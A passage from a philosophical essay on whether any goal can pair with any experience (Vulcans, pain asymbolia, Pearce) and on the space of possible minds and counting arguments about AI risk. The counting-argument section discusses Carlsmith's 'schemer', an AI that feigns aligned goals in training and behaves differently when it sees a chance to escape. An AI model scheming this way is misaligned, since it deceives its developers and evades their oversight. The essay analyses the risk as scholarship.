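Seth objects that nobody could make a perfect silicon neuron. Some neurons appear to fire partly to clear metabolic waste, so a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too. Neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so the chips would have to detect it in a huge number of places. Chalmers answers that his principle applies only to systems with the same organisation as a conscious brain, so it could be true even if no silicon system has that organisation. But if none does, nobody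 can use the principle to determine whether a silicon machine feels.

### Whether an unfeeling mind would be less intelligent

In *Consciousness*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks that some kinds of intelligence require feeling. Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence requires it to far surpass humans in almost every field, including wisdom and creative scientific work. Bostrom says this leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, but Vinding argues that an unconscious machine could not meet the definition.

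Vinding says that wisdom includes the ability to think well about ethics, and that one ethical question is whether reducing suffering matters more than making happy people happier. He argues that nobody can give an informed answer without knowing what suffering is like. An unconscious machine would also have no experience to report, so it could not contribute its own observations to the science of consciousness. Vinding concludes that it would not understand what many of the deepest questions in these fields are about.

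One reply is that this argument depends on a broad definition of intelligence, as Müller and Cannon's argument about goals did. A machine that had never suffered might lack wisdom but still predict events and make plans better than any human. Such a machine would be highly intelligent in the narrow sense that the orthogonality thesis uses.

An unfeeling machine might also do better in ethics and the science of mind than Vinding expects. The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby could not see colours, but he could learn about colour vision from experiments and other people's reports. The machine could similarly study human reports of suffering and use them to predict what people would find unbearable and which treatments would help. The comparison is not exact, because Nordby had other visual experiences to draw on and the machine would have none.

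Vinding could accept that the machine might give good answers and still deny that it understood them. Language models already write fluently about grief and pain, but this does not show whether they know what either is like. To refute the claim that intelligence in the narrow sense can exist without feeling, he would need an example of a prediction or plan that an unfeeling machine would get wrong however much it learned from people who feel. His examples concern understanding what an experience is like. Someone could lack that understanding and still be very good at getting what they want.

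## Whether any experience can accompany any goal

The goal-experience claim is that for more or less any final goal and more or less any experience, there could be a mind that pursues the goal while having the experience. If so, intelligent machines that feel need not have feelings that suit their goals, although people usually do.

"More or less" again allows for exceptions. A very simple mind probably can't feel regret, whatever its goal. Some experiences also seem to involve wanting something, so a mind that longs for a cup of tea can't want only paperclips.

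The claim that any experience can accompany any goal is obviously true on a loose reading. People fill in tax returns with a toothache, and someone can do the same job cheerfully one day and miserably the next. In these cases, the feeling comes from something other than progress towards the goal. It is harder to imagine a paperclip maximizer for which making each clip causes pain, and harder still to imagine that it doesn't mind. A person in pain normally wants the pain to end, and this goal competes with whatever else they were doing. The strongest version of the claim is that a mind could be in agony without wanting the agony to end.

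The difference between Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms of the orthogonality thesis matters here too. A mind that suffers while it works might be possible but perform badly, since people in severe pain can hardly think about anything else. A designer might avoid this by keeping the pain away from the parts of the mind that plan, but then it would be less clear that the whole mind was in pain.

### A mind with aims and no pleasure

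The easiest experience to combine with many goals may be one that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", named after the aliens in *Star Trek*, who consciously see, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. A philosophical Vulcan wouldn't eat good food for enjoyment, but it might still work to advance science or help its neighbours because it judged these things important.

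Chalmers knows of no human being like this. He mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but who has plenty of pleasant experiences. But he considers it a serious possibility that people will build conscious AI systems before they build any that feel pleasure or pain.

One objection is that every conscious state is at least slightly pleasant or unpleasant. Chalmers replies that much of what people see and think seems neutral to them, and that a scale running from negative to positive presumably has a middle. The philosopher Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, disagrees with him about whether Vulcans matter morally but finds nothing incoherent in the definition of one. He warns that it is easy to mistake a Vulcan for a person who merely lacks bodily pleasures. A motorcyclist under a powerful anaesthetic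 may feel no sensations and still be glad to have survived a crash, whereas a Vulcan couldn't be glad about anything.

A more serious objection is that a being without pleasure or displeasure would have no reason to act. Kant suggested in his lectures on metaphysics that rational beings without these feelings would know about objects but be indifferent to all of them. Chalmers answers that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. If someone can lock a door without feeling anything about it, a Vulcan could perhaps run a laboratory the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because the person locking the door probably has feelings about what is behind it. But Kant's suggestion also needs an argument, since choosing between plans does not by definition involve pleasure.

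### Delight in table legs

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a character called Peer lives as software and can rewrite his own mind. A program called his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals. In one scene, he has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he did original work in mathematics, wrote more than 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain, and each absorbed him completely.

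In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls the passage "utterly horrifying". He thinks that Peer might as well have made himself enjoy noughts and crosses, and that nobody learns anything from the 162,329th table leg that they didn't learn from the earlier ones. He questions whether Peer's life is worth living, but takes for granted that a mind could live it.

However, Peer is an easier case than he looks, because his exoself changes what he wants and what he enjoys together. As a result, he always delights in his current task. At most, the story illustrates how one kind of experience could go with many goals. It doesn't include anyone who is miserable when they succeed or delighted when they fail.

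It is also unclear whether table legs are his final goal. He expects to lose interest before he reaches 200,000, and this doesn't seem to trouble him. Perhaps his final goal is to be absorbed in something, and the table legs are a means to that. A mind whose final goal was table legs would resist the next change of vocation, however enjoyable the new work would be, just as Gandhi refuses the pill.

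Peer also gives himself invented pasts, which effectively wipe out David Hawthorne, the man he was copied from. In *Attempting Immortality*, Farnell (2000) describes a series of people linked only by a faint thread of memory, and thinks Peer may have crossed the line between changing himself and dying. That would be bad for Hawthorne but would not weaken the example, because even if the woodworker and the composer are different people, each is still a mind that delights in an arbitrary pursuit.

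### An agony that nobody minds

If a mind in constant agony made paperclips willingly and never complained, there could be an ordinary explanation. It might want relief but want paperclips more, like a runner who finishes a race on a broken toe. Or it might be unable to complain, like a paralysed patient whose anaesthetic has failed. Whether a mind could be in agony and not be bothered by it at all is a harder question, and the answer depends on what makes agony unpleasant.

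In *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure*, Aydede (2014) divides the traditional theories of pleasure into two groups. One group, felt-quality theories, holds that pleasantness is part of how an experience feels. Critics object that pleasant experiences have no feeling in common, since eating a strawberry feels nothing like having one's shoulders massaged. The philosopher Shelly Kagan compares pleasure to loudness, which people can judge across sounds as different as a symphony and falling rain.

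On a felt-quality theory, people reliably want unpleasant feelings to stop, but this link is not a necessary one. A mind could therefore feel the full awfulness of agony without wanting it to stop. If so, a machine's willingness to keep working would prove nothing about whether it was suffering.

According to attitudinal theories, a sensation's pleasantness depends on what the subject wants. The philosopher Chris Heathwood says that a sensation is pleasant if the person having it wants it, for its own sake, to be happening at that moment, and unpleasant if the person wants it not to be happening. Aydede and Fulkerson (2019), in *Reasons and Theories of Sensory Affect*, report that some theorists of this kind consider a painful pain that nobody dislikes as incoherent as a debt that nobody owes. On such a theory, a mind could have an intense burning sensation without disliking it, but it would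 not be in agony.

Attitudinal theories easily explain why pleasure and displeasure move people to act, which is mysterious if they are mere qualities like redness. But these theories imply that a toothache is unpleasant because the person wants it to end, which makes that wish look arbitrary. Most people would say that they want it to end because of how it feels.

Other theories lie between these. According to one, an unpleasant pain contains a command, encoded in the brain, to get rid of some disturbance in the body. People can ignore commands, so a mind might receive this one and keep pursuing another goal, such as making paperclips. But it is hard to see why a command would be agonising to someone who didn't care about obeying it. Aydede and Fulkerson argue that such theories fail to explain why unpleasant sensations motivate people, and they identify unpleasantness with the role it plays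 in the mind. If they are right, a mind that willingly suffers agony must still have some motivation to end it, even if that motivation never affects its behaviour.

### Whether wanting is a kind of pleasure

Under Heathwood's definition of being pleased about a fact, someone is pleased that it is raining if they want it to be raining and believe that it is. This would make Vulcans with aims almost impossible, because a Vulcan that wanted science to advance, and learned from a journal that it had, would be pleased by definition.

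Smithies gives a counterexample in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. Barbara, who is depressed but doesn't know it, wants a bar's television to stay on a game that she hopes to start enjoying. She asks the bartender not to change the channel, and he agrees. She knows she has got what she wanted, but she feels nothing. Heathwood has since suggested that only "affective" desires count, not those that merely guide behaviour. This restriction would again allow for the Vulcan, but Smithies thinks Barbara's desire is affective too, because only her depression stops her from feeling pleased.

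Smithies then explains desire in terms of pleasure, rather than explaining pleasure in terms of desire. On his theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it, or displeasure when imagining its absence. Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* is miserable because Demetrius doesn't love her, but she enjoys the thought that he might. The theory concerns imagining rather than believing because some desires vanish when people expect to satisfy them. Someone may want to see an obscure sport again only as long as she doesn't know whether she ever will.

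One of Smithies's reasons is that people usually know what they want without studying their own behaviour. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you imagine having one and notice how you feel. Another reason comes from an example by the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees turned off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thinks this state gives the man no reason to turn on a radio. Smithies concludes that the man is motivated to do it but doesn't want to, because he feels no pleasure at the thought.

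If Smithies is right, a Vulcan can exist and act but cannot want anything. He would say that it works for science because it believes this is right, which is also how he explains a person who does their duty with no pleasure in the thought of it. Chalmers answers that the man with the radios does want to turn them on, though not for an especially good reason. He adds that Vulcans differ from this man anyway, because they judge their aims to be important.

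Much of this dispute is about the word "want". Smithies accepts that a being can be motivated without desire, so a Vulcan could still have a goal by Armstrong's informal test, which depends only on the outcomes an agent reaches. Anyone worried about what a machine will do can therefore ignore the dispute, though it matters for whether the machine has anything to gain.

The willing sufferer is a harder case for Smithies. He discusses the philosopher David Lewis's imaginary madman, who feels pain as other people do but responds to it differently. In Smithies's version, the man's hand is over a flame, it hurts as much as it would hurt anyone, and he is moved to keep it there. Smithies says that the man wants the pain to stop, because he feels the same displeasure as anyone else would, but his "wires" are crossed and he acts against his own desire. On this view, a mind in agony could make paperclips,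 and could even be disposed to enjoy the thought of them, but however hard it worked, it would not be fully willing.

| Theory | Vulcan that advances science | Peer and his table legs | Mind in agony that doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasantness is a felt quality | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Unpleasantness consists in being unwanted | Possible, if satisfying its aims need not please it | Possible | Contradictory |
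| Desire is a disposition to feel pleasure | Possible, but has motives without desires | Possible | Can work without protest, but wants the agony to stop |

### Rats that want without liking

Philosophers' examples, such as Vulcans, can be hard to judge because they are imaginary, but the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have separated motivation from signs of pleasure in real animals. In a 1998 study, they used a toxin to remove up to 99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, from parts of rats' brains. They put sweet or bitter liquid into the rats' mouths and recorded their facial reactions. Normal rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter quinine, and the treated rats did the same. But animals in this condition show so little interest in food that, as Smithies notes, they may starve unless someone feeds them.

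Rats given amphetamine, which raises dopamine, run faster towards sugary food but lick their lips no more often when they eat it. They can even be motivated to eat food that seems to disgust them, wiping their mouths and shaking their heads as they eat. Berridge calls the two processes "wanting" and "liking", in quotation marks because he isn't using the words in quite their everyday senses.

Chalmers cites this work in defence of Vulcans. If one brain system produces motivation and another produces pleasure, he sees no reason in principle why a being couldn't have only the first. The experiments are good evidence that how much an animal wants something and how much pleasure it feels can vary separately at a given moment. They are weaker evidence that a creature could live its whole life without pleasure and still want things, because the rats had spent their lives learning what to want with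 both systems working.

Lip-licking is also only indirect evidence of pleasure. Rats still lick their lips after surgeons have disconnected most of the brain above the brainstem, so the licking may not show that a rat feels anything. Smithies can accept all the results. He suspects that the rats that eat disgusting food take no pleasure in the prospect of eating it. If so, his theory implies that they don't want the food, just as Quinn's man doesn't want to turn on radios.

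On the most favourable reading, the rats pursued food, a goal evolution gave them, with more or less pleasure than usual. For any experience to accompany any goal, both goals and feelings would need to be flexible in a way that no rat's are.

### Patients who feel pain and don't mind it

People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia seem closer to the willing sufferer. Fink (2011), in *Independence and Connections of Pain and Suffering*, quotes a 1988 report on a patient who put up with long pinpricks and pinches in all four limbs without pulling away. He sometimes offered his hands for testing and laughed during the tests. Such patients can still tell a prick from heat or a pinch, and can say where a pain is and how strong.

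Fink uses these cases to work out which features are essential to pain. He had always found chocolate sweet until he tried a 99% pure bar and learned that it need not be. Likewise, if people who use the word "pain" competently report pains that are not unpleasant, then pain need not be unpleasant. Since itches are unpleasant but not painful, Fink concludes that pain and unpleasantness can each occur without the other.

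This supports free pairing for pain understood as a sensation. A mind could perhaps have a strong stabbing sensation and any goal. But agony is awful by definition, and these patients' pains don't seem to be awful. An attitudinal theorist would expect what the doctors found, since the patients don't mind the sensation and don't find it unpleasant.

A woman in India who had a lobotomy for severe cramps is a harder case for such a theorist. When her surgeon visited years later, she told him cheerfully that the pain was still there. "In fact, it's still agonizing," she said. "But I don't mind." If we take her words literally, she is a willing sufferer. But she may have meant only that the sensation was as intense as ever. Fink's method depends on patients using such words as other people do, and the operation changed how she responded to pain, so it is hard to be sure she still meant the same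 thing by "agonizing".

### Why harmful things hurt

Feelings usually match what is good or bad for an animal, which would be odd if any feeling could accompany any behaviour. Burns hurt, and food tastes good when one is hungry. The American philosopher and psychologist William James used this match in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) to argue against people who thought that feelings have no effects, such as the biologist Thomas Huxley, who compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam engine. If Huxley was right, James reasoned, burns might as well have been delightful and breathing agonising, because animals would have behaved in the same way. The match would then be a coincidence. But if feelings affect behaviour, natural selection explains the match, since animals that enjoyed being burned would have been less likely to survive.

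Suppose five things help an animal survive and five harm it. If a separate coin toss decided whether each felt pleasant or unpleasant, the chance that all the helpful things would feel pleasant and all the harmful ones unpleasant would be 1 in 1,024. But the tosses may not be independent. If a single law of nature makes whatever an animal avoids feel unpleasant, there is in effect only one toss, and the match is much less of a coincidence.

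Philosophers now call the fit "psychophysical harmony", and some think James's explanation is incomplete. If pain drew animals towards things and pleasure drove them away, natural selection would favour animals that felt pain at the sight of food. So selection can explain why animals have whatever feelings make them avoid fire, but not why those feelings are unpleasant. Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett argue that the harmony is evidence that God exists. Others look for an explanation in the nature of the feelings, saying for example that pain necessarily repels whoever feels it.

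The harmony is puzzling only if mismatched minds are possible in some sense, so someone who finds it astonishing has already accepted something close to the goal-experience claim. On an attitudinal theory, a sensation that its subjects seek for its own sake isn't unpleasant, so the imagined world is contradictory. The theory therefore leaves no coincidence to explain, but it also rules out willing sufferers.

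A pairing of goal and experience can be possible in one sense but not in another. A paperclip maximizer in agony, or a contented one, might involve no contradiction and still be ruled out by the laws that connect brains or machines with feelings. For example, if Chalmers's argument about switching between a neural circuit and its silicon copy succeeds, a machine with exactly the same inner organisation as a happy human worker would not be in agony, though one that only behaved like the worker might be. A mind that the laws of nature permit might also never evolve, because if feelings have effects at all, the feelings of evolved animals had to help keep them alive. Engineers don't face this constraint, so they could give a machine strong aversive signals that never influence its choice of plan, though nobody knows whether such signals would feel like anything.

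Some people have proposed further orthogonality theses about emotion. One is that a mind's capacity for emotion is mostly independent of its intelligence and self-awareness. Another is that the emotions people and animals have, and how intense they get, are accidents of evolution and may be a tiny part of what minds like theirs could feel. On this view, despair is one kind of bad feeling that was useful to our ancestors, and there may be other kinds with no name. The idea is plausible for intensity, since nothing suggests that the worst pain a human can feel is the worst possible, but it is more speculative for entirely new emotions. Neither thesis implies that every emotion could accompany every goal.

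### Whether understanding agony means wanting it to end

The British philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering with biotechnology, holds a view that would rule out many pairings of goals and experiences. Unlike the arguments from moral truths, it starts from what agony feels like. In outline:

1. A mind does not fully understand agony unless it knows what agony feels like from the inside.
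2. Whoever feels agony can't be indifferent to it and wants it to stop.
3. Agony feels just as bad whoever has it, so the fact that some of it is mine gives it no special importance.
4. A mind that fully understood everyone's agony would therefore want it to stop everywhere.

Pearce has compared a superintelligence that felt every creature's pain to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. Such a mind could no more ignore that pain than a person can ignore having their hand on a hot stove. If he is right, a paperclip maximizer that tortured people would lack some knowledge of what its victims felt, even if it was an expert in other subjects, such as chemistry.

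The usual reply to Pearce is that someone can know her own pain is bad, and want it to stop, without caring about a stranger's. A torturer knows very well what pain is like and uses that knowledge to inflict it. Many people who eat meat accept that farm animals suffer but are not much moved by it. Pearce can answer that these people would act differently if they fully understood what the victims feel. But that answer is circular if acting differently is the only test of full understanding.

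A machine with mirror-touch synaesthesia that felt a stranger's pain as its own would not necessarily want to help the stranger. It would have a reason to stop feeling the pain, but disconnecting whatever let it feel the pain would be much easier than helping. It would prefer to help only if it already cared about the stranger's pain even when it didn't feel it.

The theories of pleasure also raise a problem for the second premise. If agony is a felt quality, a mind might have it and be indifferent, as the willing sufferer is. If agony consists in the sufferer's wish for a sensation to stop, a mind can know everything about that wish without sharing it, as a shopkeeper can know what a customer wants. Pearce's argument needs agony to be a feeling that by its nature motivates whoever has it. That may be true, and it would also explain why harmful things repel the animals they hurt. But it would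 give a mind a reason to end only the agony it feels, and a paperclip maximizer could predict people very well without feeling their agony.

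## The number of possible minds and why it disturbs people

The paperclip maximizer, Peer with his table legs and the mind that isn't bothered by its own agony are three imaginary examples of the vast number of minds that could exist. In 1984 the British philosopher Aaron Sloman published a paper about the whole set, which he called "the space of possible minds". Some people find the space more disturbing than any single mind in it.

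Ball (2022) quotes Sloman's paper at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman started from familiar differences, such as those between adults and infants, between cultures, and between chimpanzees, dogs and mice. Two identical computers can also behave very differently if they run different programs. He thought it was a mistake to look for one boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected many boundaries and "not two but many extremes". He proposed to map the space of possible minds by listing what each kind of system can do, from a thermostat upwards.

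A list of a mind's abilities may leave out whether it feels anything. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) uses Sloman's phrase and asks how consciousness is distributed across that space. If intelligence and feeling can vary independently, two minds with the same abilities could differ completely in feeling.

Yudkowsky drew his own map in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ much. Around the dot is an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which might be far more intelligent than people but would still be people in some sense. A larger region contains whatever transhumans might grow into, and the rest of the map contains minds stranger than that. Natural selection is outside the map, since it produces complicated designs without being a mind.

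Bostrom makes the same point by comparing the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the slapstick comedian Benny Hill. They seem to have had very different personalities, but he calls them close neighbours in the space of possible minds. An observer might not be able to tell their brains apart side by side, and under a microscope the brains would look even more alike, with the same layers and the same types of neuron.

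Bostrom adds in a footnote that differences that look small can have profound effects. Arendt and Hill had similar anatomy but spent their working days very differently. How similar two minds are therefore depends on what one measures, and there is no agreed measure that covers all possible minds.

### The argument from size

A computer stores a program as a string of bits, each of which is 0 or 1, and there are 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits. If a billion bits (125 megabytes) are enough to specify a mind, there could be as many as 2^1,000,000,000 designs, a number with about 301 million digits. The true number would be smaller, because most strings do nothing useful and many do the same thing as others.

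Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* reaches the same figure by imagining a billion yes-or-no choices in the design of a mind, while Yudkowsky's essay allows a trillion bits. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many. For example, there could be a mind for each whole number, with that number as its favourite.

Yudkowsky argues that there are so many possible minds that almost any logically consistent property belongs to at least one of them. Each of the 2^1,000,000,000 designs is a potential counterexample to the claim that every mind has some property P, and a potential example for the claim that at least one mind has it.

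He also has an explanation for why people believe otherwise. They imagine themselves in the machine's place and ask what they would do, or they think of a reason they would refuse to do something and picture a ghost inside the machine that reads its program and refuses to follow it. Others protect their generalisation by defining anything that breaks it as not really a mind.

The word "chances" suggests that the designs are like lottery tickets. Suppose each design had its own separate probability ε of lacking P. The probability that all N designs have P would then be

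(1 − ε)^N

If ε is one in a million and N is ten million, this is about 0.005%. With 2^1,000,000,000 designs, it is effectively zero.

But if ε is exactly zero, the result is 1 however large N is. One short proof can cover infinitely many cases, as with Geraschenko's prime factorisations or the proof that no whole number is both even and odd. Counting designs cannot establish whether a similar proof exists for minds.

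A claim that some possible mind has a certain property can be false even when the property is consistent. One example is the claim that some design specified in a billion bits would recite a particular list of two billion random bits without outside help. There are 2^1,000,000,000 such designs, so the claim has that many chances to be true. But each design can recite only one list, and there are 2^2,000,000,000 lists, so the claim is false for almost all of them. This result depends on the billion-bit limit, because a longer program could recite any of the lists.

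Yudkowsky's restriction to logically consistent properties handles the case of odd and even numbers, but it doesn't settle the main dispute. Someone who thinks that moral truths motivate every mind that grasps them will say that a superintelligence that grasps them and doesn't care is as impossible as an odd number divisible by two. To answer, a defender of the orthogonality thesis needs an argument about morality and motivation rather than about the number of possible minds.

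The argument from size is more useful against generalisations with no reasoning behind them. If someone says that every advanced mind would be curious or get bored, but can't explain why, the variety of possible designs is a good reason to doubt the claim. Arbital adds that most minds may still share a property, and suggests only that people who dislike that property could look for an unusual design without it.

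### Why number is not probability

Hostile designs can far outnumber friendly ones without being likely to be built, because developers don't choose designs at random. Suppose 990 of 1,000 possible designs are hostile. A random draw has a 99% chance of producing a hostile machine, but a careful developer who builds one of the other ten in 95% of attempts has only a 5% chance of producing a hostile one.

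If someone then discovers another 99,000 hostile designs, 99.99% of all designs will be hostile. The developer's risk stays at 5% unless the discovery makes it harder to build one of the ten friendly designs. A careless or malicious developer could have a risk far above 99% even with the original thousand designs.

When nobody knows how developers will choose among designs, the principle of indifference gives every design the same probability. But those probabilities depend on how people describe the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 blog post, illustrates this with a nineteenth-century puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draws a random chord, which is a straight line from one point on the circle to another. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

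| Way of choosing the chord | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord with that point as its middle | 1/4 |

Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, so each gives a different answer. A "random" chord has no definite meaning until someone says how they will draw it. According to the post, the same is true of a "random" superintelligence. Spreading probability evenly over goals, over programs or over the settings of a neural network might give very different results.

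### The dispute over counting arguments

A counting argument is the claim that, without some reason to expect good outcomes, bad ones are more likely because there are more of them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, used such an argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. A "schemer" is an AI that pretends during training to want what its developers want, so that it can pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith reasoned that an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could do well with almost any long-term goal. In this sense, there are more possible schemers than possible honest AIs that do well in training.

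Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that has learned a general rule has to give specific answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answer. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to learn the rule, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that memorise.

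One example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. Its training data contained only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A table of answers could be right about those 992 pairs and list any of 19,999 possible sums for each of the others. A table picked at random from all those that fit the training data would get only about one in 20,000 of the new sums right. In practice, networks trained on problems like this learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

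Researchers can also find bad networks. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new cases. Ordinary training avoids them, even though some are very similar to the networks it produces.

Other critics compare counting arguments to creationism. Gyges writes in *Counting Arguments and AI* that creationists count a protein's possible sequences, observe that hardly any work, and conclude that nature could never have found a working one by chance. But evolution builds on sequences that already work, so the fraction of all sequences that work is a poor guide to what it will find. The comparison fits arguments that treat training as a random draw, though evolution's success with proteins doesn't show that AI training will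 produce the intended goals.

One reply to the parody is that it counts tables of answers when it should count the settings of a network, which are what training adjusts. Many settings can give the same answers, and more settings produce simple rules than complicated ones. Suppose all programs are 30 bits long. A rule that needs ten bits leaves 20 free to be anything, so about a million programs carry it out. A rule that needs 25 bits leaves five free, so only 32 programs do. Counted this way, settings that produce simple general rules easily outnumber those that produce complicated memorised ones, as experiments would lead us to expect.

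Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in the comments on the essay that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A specification that leaves the goal blank, to be filled by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory, is shorter than one that says the goal is to be helpful, and it covers many more goals. Byrnes adds that an AI clever enough to scheme will give the right answers in training whatever its goal is. Good training results would then do little to distinguish good goals from bad ones.

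This makes the parody less damaging to Carlsmith's argument, because the test that exposes a memoriser would not expose a schemer. But this reply applies only to an AI that already understands its training and plans around it. Byrnes accepts that if such scheming isn't a serious possibility for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom.

For less capable systems, experiments can show which goals training favours. A commenter cites one by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI learned to play a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ran to the right and ignored the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a few per cent of the training games was enough for the AI to learn to collect it, even though a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those games.

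Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument doesn't justify a figure that low, since it removes only one reason to expect scheming. They also offer some evidence that scheming is unlikely. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape. But they mention this evidence only briefly, and it would have to be very strong to support a figure of 0.1%.

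The 2026 post revived the argument two years later. One commenter accepted that nobody knows the right way to assign probabilities to minds, but argued that almost any reasonable way would make friendly goals rare unless someone built in a preference for them. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and answered with an example from biology. Of all possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, yet it was not very hard for a selection process to favour legs.

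Both of them thought counting provides some evidence. It seems reasonable to start with a low probability of friendliness when you know nothing about how developers will build an AI, just as a guess at a stranger's telephone number is probably wrong. But developers train their systems on human writing and test what they do, and the results are better evidence than the number of possible minds, whether or not they are encouraging.

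### Whether the horror lies in the size

None of this explains why the space itself disturbs people. Mindplex's *The Astonishing Vastness of Mind Space* (2023) comes close to saying that its size is the reason. The essay pictures a superintelligence as a sum:

ASI = m₁I₁ + m₂I₂ + … + mₙIₙ + X

Each I is a human ability, such as musical or spatial intelligence, and each m is how many times greater the machine's version of it is. X is an "alien extra" that no human has. The essayist fears that X could be the largest part of the sum, though people usually imagine a superintelligence as just the magnified human abilities. A similar sum for ethics adds an unknown X to magnified human concerns. Nobody could calculate either sum, since musical ability, for example, has no agreed unit, but they make the worry clear.

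The essayist also remarks that readers can easily dismiss strange creatures as "just" science fiction. A stronger claim goes further, saying that the horror lies in the number of possible minds and not in any example. It has no standard statement, but a reconstruction might go like this:

1. People take comfort in assuming that any mind would resemble theirs in what it wants or feels.
2. A single strange mind need not disturb this assumption. People can laugh at the paperclip maximizer as silly, pity the willing sufferer, or decide never to build either.
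3. If the space of possible minds is as large as it seems, minds resemble each other only where they have a common origin or some other reason to be alike.
4. Dismissing one example, or refusing to build it, leaves all the others possible.
5. What disturbs people is therefore the size of the space, because it takes away the assumption and no decision about a particular mind can restore it.

The third step depends on variety more than on number. A space of infinitely many kind, sensible people who differed only in their favourite whole number would disturb nobody. A space of five minds could be much more disturbing if no two of them shared a single want or feeling.

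The American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft described something like this loss of comfort. In his stories, people who glimpse the true nature of the universe often lose their minds. *Cosmicism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies his outlook to AI and emphasises that his universe is indifferent to humanity. A being whose goals take no account of people could destroy them without hating them. The paper also emphasises the scale of Lovecraft's creatures and how little anyone can understand them.

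Lovecraft's stories fit the reconstruction only in part, because a single creature can be enough to drive someone mad. Its victims are horrified by what it implies about everything else, much as one rat in a restaurant kitchen makes customers worry about the rest of the kitchen. When one example horrifies people as evidence about the whole space of possible minds, it is hard to separate their reaction to the example from their reaction to the size of the space.

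### Strangers close to home

If people are disturbed by the loss of resemblance to us, even minds near the human dot may disturb them. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith examines Yudkowsky's view that human value is "fragile", meaning that a very powerful agent whose values differ slightly from ours could produce a future with almost nothing good in it. For instance, an agent with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever.

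Carlsmith asks why this should apply only to machines. Some of his friends think endless repetition of a perfect experience would be fine, so by Yudkowsky's standard they might ruin the future too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. Arendt and Hill could be close together in the space of possible minds and still each want a future the other would find worthless.

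The same mistrust can extend to a person's own future self. Values may shift after someone reads a book or falls in love, so anyone who took the reasoning to its limit would trust only themselves at this very moment. Carlsmith questions several of the assumptions behind this conclusion, including how fragile value is, and doesn't accept it. He says Yudkowsky doesn't either. But his argument counts against the idea that the problem comes from the vast number of possible minds, because if tiny differences in values matter so much, the differences among humans are already enough to cause it.

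In *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith asks whether strange desires are frightening in themselves. He imagines a group of people who are kind and law-abiding and spend all their spare money on paperclips. They keep stacks of boxes in their gardens, and the richer ones own warehouses. Their neighbours might find them odd, but in a liberal society the neighbours would have no more reason to interfere with them than with stamp collectors.

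Carlsmith uses the example to separate two fears about AI. The first is that machines will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments. The second is that machines will fill the future with things people consider worthless. An agent with familiar values could still do the kind of harm described in the first. For example, a utilitarian with enough power might decide that the atoms in human bodies would produce more happiness in some other form. People's safety from a powerful neighbour depends on what Carlsmith calls niceness, which includes giving some weight to what others want because they want it.

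This suggests a better version of the reconstruction's first step. People need other minds to leave them alone or, better still, to care what happens to them. They don't need those minds to resemble theirs in most respects, since they live peacefully beside others with very different tastes. The space of possible minds guarantees neither resemblance nor niceness, because a mind could lack either. But if a mind is nice, most of its strangeness is harmless.

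### One mind in agony, and many admirable ones

The claim that no single example is horrible is false. A mind in endless agony would be horrible even if it were the only other mind in the universe. The aliens in Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, whom Carlsmith mentions, would also be horrible, because they eat their own conscious children. Both are appalling regardless of how many other minds are possible.

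A defender could answer that these cases horrify people in a different way, because thinking about a mind in agony makes people feel for the victim, while thinking about the space of possible minds makes them feel less at home in the universe. This distinction is plausible, but it reduces the original claim to a weaker one, that the size of the space adds a second kind of disturbance. The size also adds no suffering, since minds that never exist don't suffer, however many of them are possible.

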